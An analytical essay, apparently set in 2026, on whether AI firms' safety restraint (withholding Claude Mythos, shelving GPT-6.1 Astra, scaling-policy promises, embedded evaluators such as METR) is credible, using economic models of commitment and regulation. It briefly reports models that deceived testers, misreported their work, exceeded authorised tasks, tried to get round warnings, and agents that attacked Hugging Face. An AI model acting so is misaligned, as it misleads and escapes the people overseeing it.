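On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Mythos produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with under 1% for its predecessor. It had also found thousands of serious flaws, 99% of them still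 unfixed. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could fix their software first.

Amodei later said that Anthropic had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards. The company could still use Mythos in its own research during those four months, so the delay reduced the time it had to sell the model but did not necessarily slow its research. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. On that one skill, Anthropic's advantage over the Chinese developer lasted about eight months, and it withheld the model from most customers for four of those months.

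Anthropic also received a lot of free publicity. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* (2026) calls exclusivity a powerful marketing tool and reports that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the initial list. Within days, the board of an Asian lender had called in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access too. Anthropic also gave away $100 million in credits for using the model. If computing costs 55 cents per dollar of sales, honouring the credits would cost about $55 million, and some recipients would probably become paying customers.

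Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether Anthropic talked of danger to hide that it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. A shortage would have made withholding the model cheaper. Suppose an hour on Anthropic's machines would have earned $12 with Mythos and $10 with an older model, and customers were already using every machine. Withholding Mythos would then cost only $2 an hour. But a shortage doesn't explain the choice of partners. A company that is only short of machines can charge a high price and sell to whoever will pay it. It has no obvious reason to give scarce capacity away to organisations that will use it to fix software.

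Fear of imitation is another possible commercial reason to restrict a model's release. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models. After each release, open-source developers, mainly in China, distil the model, which means training a cheaper one on its answers. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't use, so a restricted release protects the developer's investment for a while.

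All of this can be true even if the danger is real. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi accepts Anthropic's account because the company had publicly demonstrated many bugs and persuaded the biggest technology and cybersecurity firms to cooperate. A false alarm would have backfired quickly. He is probably right, but a real danger makes the restraint weaker evidence of what kind of firm Anthropic is. If selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have let criminals attack most of the world's software, an opportunistic firm would also have held it back for fear of lawsuits.

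In February 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release in full and published it in stages over the year. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that Amodei led the team that built the model and that Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, made the public case for the delay. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, although thezvi thinks the worry was reasonable at the time. OpenAI then had hardly any commercial business, so even modest publicity could have outweighed any lost business. With Mythos, Anthropic had much better evidence of danger and much more revenue at stake.

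By the end of November 2026 Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in internal and commercial model launches had led to "costly delays". According to Tech Trenches, the pause applies to some newer models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse. But the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so its customers had models only three weeks old. If the next model would raise sales by 5%, each week of waiting would cost about $65 million in revenue. The loss would be smaller at first, while the current models still compared well with competitors', and would grow once rivals released better ones. How long Anthropic keeps the pause after that point will be more informative than its decision to start it.

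### GPT-6.1 Astra and its cheaper sibling

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

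One day later OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says nearly matches its existing flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on several kinds of work at a fifth of the price. OpenAI must have been preparing Sol for some time, so it probably didn't build the model to replace GPT-6.1 Astra. But when OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, it knew that customers would soon have something new to buy. Suppose the shelved model would have brought in $1 billion, and customers instead spent $800 million of that on OpenAI's other models. The company would have given up only $200 million in sales.

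A commercial explanation also fits well. Businesses buy models like Astra to complete long tasks without supervision, and an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a faulty product. OpenAI was already in trouble over the incidents involving Hugging Face and US government websites. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, Australia's prime minister had also criticised it for taking too long to report a June intrusion into a public health portal. As with OpenAI's training pauses, an opportunistic firm might well have done the same after such incidents.

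OpenAI had reasons to go ahead, since the model was better at complex tasks and the company's developer conference was about to begin. Its decision to hold back is therefore some evidence of care, but weaker evidence than Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, because Anthropic was threatened with punishment for refusing.

The release of Sol hints at OpenAI's standard. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives results from two of OpenAI's safety tests. The Astra figures appear to be for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

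| Model | Failures in a computer-use stress test | Attempts to get round warnings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.4% | 64.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 17.4% |

The new Sol did much better than the old one but slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it would have replaced. OpenAI may have tested whether each model improved on its predecessor, a weaker standard than requiring every new release to be as safe as the safest model on sale.

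Altman also ruled out a stock-market listing in 2026 and told CNBC that "this is a time to put safety and mission first". The listing would have raised a lot of money, but OpenAI would also have had to explain a series of security failures to new shareholders, so it might lose little by waiting, or even gain. OpenAI deserves the same scepticism here as Anthropic does when its restraint suits its business.

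### The race to the top

A firm also benefits if its competitors adopt the same restraint. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on this. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, those companies take more interest in it "almost without fail". He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

His evidence is one-sided, because the recruits he hears from are those who accepted, and he can't know all the reasons another company changed its policy. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will praise a practice whether or not it influenced them, which would give the other companies a false impression. A proper test would need a neutral record of why candidates declined offers and the dates when each company changed its practices. No such independent study seems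 to exist.

There is some public evidence of imitation. Anthropic published a policy linking stricter safeguards to more capable models in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, the British government had asked developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul the following May, many companies promised to do so. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but government pressure could explain it even if recruits had no influence.

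Altman's promise to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators is a clearer case of one company following another. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, which gave the company a pressing reason to invite outside scrutiny. thezvi also says that the companies aren't giving evaluators quite the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. A competitor can adopt a practice in name without taking on the burdensome part.

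Competitors sometimes exploit a firm's restraint instead of matching it. Constantin reports Amodei's remark that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are, and that rivals sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against the company. This supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic loses sales because of the safeguards. But it is also evidence against a general race to the top, because at least some rivals expect to win customers by being less strict. Dubach argues that the race-to-the-top theory now conflicts with what Anthropic has become, a company valued at $183 billion by September 2025.

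A burden costs a firm much less when its competitors copy it. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million to run and drives away customers who would have earned the firm $100 million. Acting alone, the firm loses $120 million. If all its competitors adopt the safeguard, those customers can't avoid it by switching, and the firm loses only $20 million. If trust is worth $100 million, as in the earlier examples, losing $120 million would deter an opportunistic firm but losing $20 million wouldn't. An opportunistic leader that expects its rivals to follow quickly can therefore take on a burden that would otherwise deter it.

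Delays work the same way, since a firm that waits six weeks keeps its full lead if its rivals all wait six weeks too. The public may be better protected when everyone waits, which is the result Amodei says he wants, but observers then learn little about a company from its decision to join in. They learn more when a firm acts first without knowing whether others will follow.

### The share price on November 30

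Anthropic's investors didn't seem to mind its restraint. On November 30, when Amodei announced the pretraining delay, the shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. WPXI reported that they closed at $106.45, up 15.9%. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that investors expected the company to gain more from the delay than it lost.

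But the 8% move is too large for the delay alone to plausibly explain. Scripps News valued the company at around $1.3 trillion, so the move was worth about $100 billion, more than a year of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate. Six extra weeks of work on security and alignment could hardly be worth that much. Investors had also known about the delay since October, from the prospectus.

*Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that MSCI, which compiles stock-market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global index at the close of trading that day. This probably also had a large effect. Funds that track the index had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, and other traders could buy earlier in the day in anticipation. Few shares were available. At $83 each, the $81 billion offering amounted to about 980 million shares, or roughly 7% of the company, and many existing shareholders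 could not sell until December 15.

The price had also been swinging widely. Economists who study how news affects a share usually measure its normal movement over a hundred or more earlier trading days, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six. In that time the company's value had fallen by about a third from its first-day peak of $2 trillion, and the shares had briefly dropped below their issue price. If such a stock typically moved by 6% a day (one standard deviation), it would rise by 8% or more on about one day in 11 even without important news.

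Even a reliable estimate of the market's reaction wouldn't show why investors reacted that way. They might have welcomed better protection against theft, or expected Amodei's proposed law to hold back competitors. *Anthropic-Aktie* mentions the view that putting safety ahead of speed leaves a company better placed with regulators, but stresses that this is an interpretation and not proof. Each explanation has different implications for a legislator.

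## Whether a burden can be checked and whether it can be dropped

People who bought Anthropic's shares on November 30 couldn't check whether the company had put off its training run, and nothing obliged it to keep waiting until January. Most self-imposed burdens leave outsiders in a similar position. To judge a burden, they need to know whether they can check that the company is bearing it, and what the company would lose by dropping it.

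Some burdens are easy to see. Customers notice when they can't buy a model, and the Pentagon noticed when Anthropic refused its terms. But a delay inside a laboratory is almost invisible to outsiders, and they can't check a promise about what a company will do in a future emergency until the emergency comes.

### What a promise costs before it falls due

Suppose a company promises to pause if its models become dangerous, which has a 10% chance of happening. The pause would cost $2 billion. As in the earlier examples, being trusted is worth $100 million to any firm. If the danger arose, a careful firm would value the safety gained by pausing at $1.2 billion, so its net cost would be $800 million. An opportunistic firm would place no value on that safety. A firm that broke the promise would face a penalty in lost customers, fines or disgrace.

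| Penalty for breaking the promise | Careful firm | Opportunistic firm |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Promises, but would break it | Promises, but would break it |
| $900 million | Promises and would keep it | Promises, but would break it |
| $1.5 billion | Promises and would keep it | Refuses to promise |

With a penalty of $100 million, the promise costs either firm an expected $10 million and earns it trust worth $100 million. Both firms make the promise, but even the careful one would break it, because the penalty is less than the $800 million it would lose by keeping it. With a penalty of $900 million, observers can tell the firms apart only after the danger has arrived. With a penalty of $1.5 billion, the opportunist expects to lose $150 million by promising, so it refuses at the start.

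The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. If outsiders would notice only half of all breaches, a $1.5 billion penalty deters no better than a certain penalty of $750 million, and both firms would again make the promise and break it. A firm that decides for itself whether its models are dangerous may not even need to break the promise, because it can conclude that they are safe.

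### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and set safeguards for each. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company ran the tests and judged the results itself, and its board could amend the policy.

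Anthropic's promise had some effect. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards of the third level. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against some employees who might steal the model's weights. This may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it would have met the old standard.

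On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The company would now delay development only if it had a significant lead and saw a material risk of catastrophe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular reports on its models' risks and published safety goals on which the company grades itself.

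Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that stopping Anthropic's training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could achieve the security that the highest levels required.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to its president, gave a less obvious reason. He thought the old rule distorted the company's judgement. If a finding of danger would force a pause that staff believed would achieve little, they had a strong motive to find the model below the threshold or the safeguards good enough. Once the finding no longer forces a pause, they can describe the danger more honestly.

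Critics answered that a company can publish any number of risk reports without ever making an expensive decision. Some predicted that Anthropic would abandon any safeguard that meant months of delay as soon as it faced the choice. Defenders replied that the new policy gave outsiders more to examine, and that Anthropic was openly asking for laws because it didn't think companies should make these decisions alone.

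Karnofsky is probably right about the distortion, but his argument also supports a different remedy. If staff can't judge a model fairly when a pause depends on the result, the company could keep the rule and have someone else judge the model. Anthropic instead removed the consequence and continued to make the judgement itself. The condition that it have a significant lead requires another judgement from the company, and Amodei's own estimate that only a few months usually separate the top American developers suggests this condition might seldom be met.

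Dropping the promise shows that it was weak evidence in 2023 of what Anthropic would do in 2026, and investors, recruits and officials who relied on it got less than they expected. It doesn't show that Anthropic was insincere in 2023, because in the table a careful firm also breaks its word when the penalty is small. In the week it dropped the promise, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions of dollars. Nine months later it put off pretraining, although its policy no longer contained the promise. Both decisions are better evidence than the promise was, because Anthropic accepted the burdens when they arose.

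OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The record on other promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights and help people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. In a 2025 study, Jennifer Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

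These figures show that outsiders couldn't check whether 11 companies protected their models, not that the companies left them unprotected. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but a company could let an auditor confirm that its defences meet a standard without publishing how they work.

Even a promise to publish something can lead to a dispute over definitions. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a commitment from the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had called the first release experimental and said it was keeping its commitments. The dates were public, but nobody had the authority to decide whether the commitment covered experimental releases.

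OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a far larger promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

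Keeping this promise could mean giving up most of OpenAI's business, but OpenAI had hardly any business when it made the promise in 2018. By late 2026 someone could argue that Anthropic fitted the description. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not sufficiently safety-conscious, that its chances of success were below even, or that OpenAI was closer to building AGI. No outside body can overrule any of these answers. The clause may be evidence of what the founders believed, but a legislator shouldn't count on it.

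### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators could fix part of this problem by doing some of the judging in the company's place. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of verifying that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess both its training process and its finished products. He called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

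He also wanted them to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Under one proposal, company employees would watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

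Anthropic published its terms on October 15. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

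METR's six people can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Employees may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it can remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

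That right to object is valuable because hiding a finding is riskier when evaluators can announce that a redaction was unjustified. Suppose evaluators have a 50% chance of finding what a careless company wants to hide. If the company could suppress two findings in five without anyone knowing, the chance of exposure would fall to 30%. In the earlier example, an inspection deterred an opportunistic firm only if that chance was above roughly one in three, so at 30% the firm would let the inspectors in.

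Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but adds that many details are undecided. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic set four conditions for evaluators of frontier models: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. Accenture doesn't obviously meet the last condition, because Anthropic pays it directly. It also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and formed a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to more of them.

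The $1 billion is also a weaker commitment than it sounds. Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest" at least that much over five years, which isn't an obligation to do so. If Anthropic spent half, it isn't clear that anybody could demand the rest.

OpenAI says it normally redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. To investigate the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

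The evaluators also admitted that a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. That worry was enough to make them consider the company's feelings, without any need for payment or threats.

### METR's independence

Some critics say that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to judge the company fairly. METR's own statements contradict them on direct payments. METR's *Featured Research* says it accepts no payment for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR's founder, writing as elizabethbarnes in an appeal for donations, said it had never accepted payment from frontier laboratories for evaluations. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* says METR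 was to use its own resources for the embedded work at Anthropic.

METR says it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This rule matters more since Anthropic's listing gave many of its employees wealth they can donate.

The charge about investors has some basis. METR lists funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. It also lists support from individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic. A ban on donations from AI companies' employees doesn't cover investors. But METR's listed supporters also include the British government's AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts, so some of its income comes from sources with no evident stake in Anthropic.

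Even a complete list of METR's donors would not settle whether it is independent of the companies. METR's staff and Anthropic's safety researchers come from the same small community, and an evaluator may hope to work at Anthropic. METR also depends on access that only the companies can give. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

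METR's conduct is therefore better evidence than its accounts. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research at an earlier stage than Anthropic assumed.

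A captive evaluator would probably not have published that, and six months later METR reported that a large acceleration had happened. Outsiders could now check Anthropic's reasoning, but the company didn't have to stop anything because of the review.

### The November report

METR estimated in its November 5 report that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The 11-week investigation behind the report began before Anthropic's embedded evaluator scheme and remained separate from it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause.

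Outsiders could not have made this estimate from the models on sale, because METR used the scores of three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but hadn't released. METR also reported that employees with access to the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it has some of the weaknesses METR criticised in May.

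The report has many gaps. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that an explanation of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could also cite commercial sensitivity.

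thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. METR says it found no significant ones. Whether AI will soon improve itself much faster depends largely on that finding, and readers have to take it on trust.

The report is weaker evidence of METR's independence than the May review, because its central finding alarmed people who worry about AI but was also good news for prospective investors in a company about to go public. But according to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected such a large acceleration, so the finding didn't simply confirm what they already believed.

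The report also gave outsiders a way to test one of Anthropic's rules, though Anthropic still decides whether to accept their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

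### How bank examiners differ

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where supervisors place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison works against Anthropic. He says large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of experience, while six people will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the documents.

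Six METR examiners isn't obviously too few for a company of Anthropic's size. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or roughly one for every 4,000 employees. METR has about one for every 880 at Anthropic. But most bank employees do routine work that needs little inspection, and an AI laboratory changes faster than a bank. The 65 examiners also failed to prevent the "London Whale" trades, on which JPMorgan lost about $6 billion that year.

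The more important difference is who employs the examiners. A bank can't choose or dismiss them, and it has no say in what they tell their superiors. It pays compulsory fees to the supervisory agency, which pays the examiners. Anthropic chose METR and Accenture, negotiated what they could see and pays one of them.

A bank supervisor can also order changes. Its detailed findings usually stay confidential, but the bank has to act on them. METR can tell the public much more than a bank examiner can, but it cannot compel Anthropic to act. This may be enough for now for a legislator who wants information, but stopping a dangerous training run will require someone with the authority to do so.

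Evaluators that a firm admits voluntarily can still make a promise harder to drop. Anthropic could rewrite its scaling policy with its board's approval, but if it removed METR's access after a critical finding, journalists and officials would want to know why. Anthropic would probably be penalized much more for that than for changing a technical document few people have read.

### Ways to bind a future self

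A company that wants to keep a promise can give someone else the power to enforce it. Law is the strongest way to do this, because a company can't repeal a law by itself. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in as revenue about every eight minutes. The law also lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

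A company's binding document may differ from the one its admirers have read. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy. According to thezvi, this shows that the company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

A contract can bind a company if the other side wants to enforce it. The escrow deposit described earlier works this way, because a trustee has a duty to withhold the money after a breach. An evaluator's contract could also guarantee three years of access and make the company pay if it ended that access early. But existing contracts often bind the evaluator more than the developer. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

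Liability applies after an injury, when a company that ignored its own safety policy will find it harder to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. This gives even an opportunistic firm a reason to follow its policy, but also a reason to promise less. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave this liability intact, so that a company couldn't escape a claim just by showing that it had complied with the law. This is a point in his favour, since a firm that wanted regulation to protect it from claims would ask for the opposite.

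A company can also give decision rights to people who don't profit from its sales. In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and gained the right to elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 left a safety committee of its nonprofit parent with the power to halt a release. OpenAI made commitments about this to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so it would have to answer to them if it broke those commitments. In both companies, the power constrains management only if its holders are willing to use it.

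The easiest way to make a commitment checkable is to publish a trigger, a fact that will set off a stated action. If a company says only "We will pause if the risk becomes unacceptable", the company decides when to pause and for how long. It has much less discretion if it says "We will pause for 60 days if METR finds that our research has sped up threefold", because METR does the measuring and anyone can count the days. The company could still break this promise, but it could no longer avoid the pause by changing its mind about whether the condition had been met.

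Like the escrow deposit, all of these methods weaken if the company becomes much more powerful. Patell and Guest find credible commitment hardest when the United States alone is certain to acquire the threatening technology, because the penalty would have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain by breaking its word. They think credible commitment may require both major policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

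Their reasons apply well to companies too. American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary if the voters benefited. Customers and shareholders might be just as forgiving of an AI company that broke a safety promise and produced a better model.

Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that make the feared behaviour difficult or impossible instead of just expensive. A company could do this on a small scale. If it leased its reserved computers to someone else until March and had nowhere else to train its next model, it couldn't start training in January.

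They are more hopeful about cases where the future is uncertain. A foreign government that is sure the United States will gain the technology and abuse it needs almost complete reassurance. If it sees a 50% chance that the United States will gain the technology and a 50% chance that it would then abuse it, the danger starts at 25%, and a measure that halves that danger may be enough to prevent a war. No AI company is certain to pull away from its rivals either, so a moderately binding promise could be useful to a worried official.

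Governments can also punish companies, whereas no higher authority can punish the United States. A legislature can make a company's promise binding while the company still has close rivals and ordinary reasons to obey. The company's voluntary commitment then has to last only until the law takes effect, so it is much easier to believe than a promise to behave well forever.

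## How a costly rule can profit the firm that asks for it

When a company's voluntary burden becomes law, the company stops losing customers to competitors that never accepted it. If the law costs those competitors much more, the company can even earn more than it did before anyone bore the burden. An opportunistic leading company might therefore adopt a safety measure and campaign to make it compulsory, just as a careful one would.

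### Why governments might serve an industry

The classic explanation is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians can supply. Stigler claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily" for the industry's benefit. An industry can ask the state for money, but it usually prefers a barrier to new competitors, because newcomers could claim a share of any subsidy. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voters don't have time to study and vote on every such decision.

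Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. He also saw limits to an industry's power, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market and outsiders can demand a say. When the United States restricted oil imports, the smallest refiners got quotas that were, relative to their oil use, three times as large as those of the largest refiners. A leading firm that asks for regulation can't be sure of getting the version it wants. Stigler's most famous line overclaims, according to a critique published in ProMarket fifty years after his article.

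Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, corrected the theory in 1976 by arguing that officials seek support from several groups at once. Suppose an industry with costs of $40 a unit sells 40 million units at $60, and loses a million sales for every dollar it adds to the price. Its profit would be highest at $70. Raising the price from $60 to $61 would add $19 million to profits and cost customers $39.5 million. Raising it from $69 to $70 would add only $1 million and still cost customers $30.5 million. An official who needs support from both the industry and its customers will set the price below $70.

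According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman has since softened Stigler's claim, noting that even rules with real health or safety benefits can reduce competition.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole model a Congress that knows less about an industry's costs than the industry does and relies on an agency to find out. Suppose Congress would require a safeguard only if it cost less than $50 million. If the agency discovers that it costs $20 million, the industry gains by persuading the agency to keep quiet. An interest group therefore has more power when it benefits from Congress's ignorance. In the working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that the group willing to pay most simply wins. One defence against this influence is to reduce what the industry can gain or lose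 from the agency's decisions.

In the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 story of the bootleggers and Baptists, the alliance depends on the details of the law. A ban on selling liquor on Sundays suited both groups, but an effective ban on drinking it would have satisfied the Baptists and ruined the bootleggers' Sunday trade. Anyone who suspects a similar alliance behind a bill should therefore look for clauses that help the sponsor's business without adding to the public's protection.

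### When higher costs raise the leader's profit

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why a firm might prefer this method to a price war. In a price war, a large firm loses money faster than its small rivals and can only hope to recover it later. Rivals with higher costs cut their output quickly, so the firm can raise its price or sell more even if they all stay in business. The method may also cost the firm very little, for example if it obtains a compulsory product standard that excludes rivals.

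The effect is easiest to calculate for two firms that sell the same product and each decide how much to produce. Suppose the price in dollars is 100 minus their total output in millions of units. If the leader produces q₁ at a unit cost of c₁ and the rival produces q₂ at c₂, the leader's profit in millions of dollars is

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁

The leader earns most when it produces half of 100 − c₁ − q₂. The rival makes the same calculation with its own cost, and solving the two equations together gives

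q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

At that output the leader's margin on each unit equals q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. If both firms have costs of $40 per unit, each produces 20 million units and earns $400 million a year. The table shows what happens when a burden adds to those costs.

| Added cost per unit: leader | Added cost per unit: rival | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
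| $0 | $0 | $400 million | $400 million | $60 |
| $3 | $0 | $324 million | $441 million | $61 |
| $3 | $3 | $361 million | $361 million | $62 |
| $3 | $6 | $400 million | $289 million | $63 |
| $3 | $9 | $441 million | $225 million | $64 |

If the leader alone accepts a burden of $3 a unit, it loses $76 million a year and its rival gains $41 million. A rule that adds $3 to both firms' costs recovers about half of the leader's loss. If the rule instead adds $9 to the rival's cost, the leader earns $441 million, which is $41 million more than it earned with no burden. The leader still pays the extra $3 a unit, but the price rises from $60 to $64, which more than covers it.

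In the formula for q₁, each dollar added to the leader's own cost reduces its output by two-thirds of a million units, while each dollar added to the rival's cost increases the leader's output by a third of a million. The leader therefore profits from a rule only if it raises the rival's cost by more than twice as much as the leader's own. A rule requiring a safety filter that costs every developer about the same per query would reduce the leader's profit.

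The factor of two changes with the number of firms. In a market of five, if a rule raises all four rivals' costs by the same amount, the leader gains when that amount is more than 1.25 times the increase in its own costs. If three rivals face the same increase as the leader and only the fifth firm faces a larger one, the fifth firm's increase must again be more than twice the leader's. A rule that hurts one struggling competitor may do little for a leader that still has several strong rivals.

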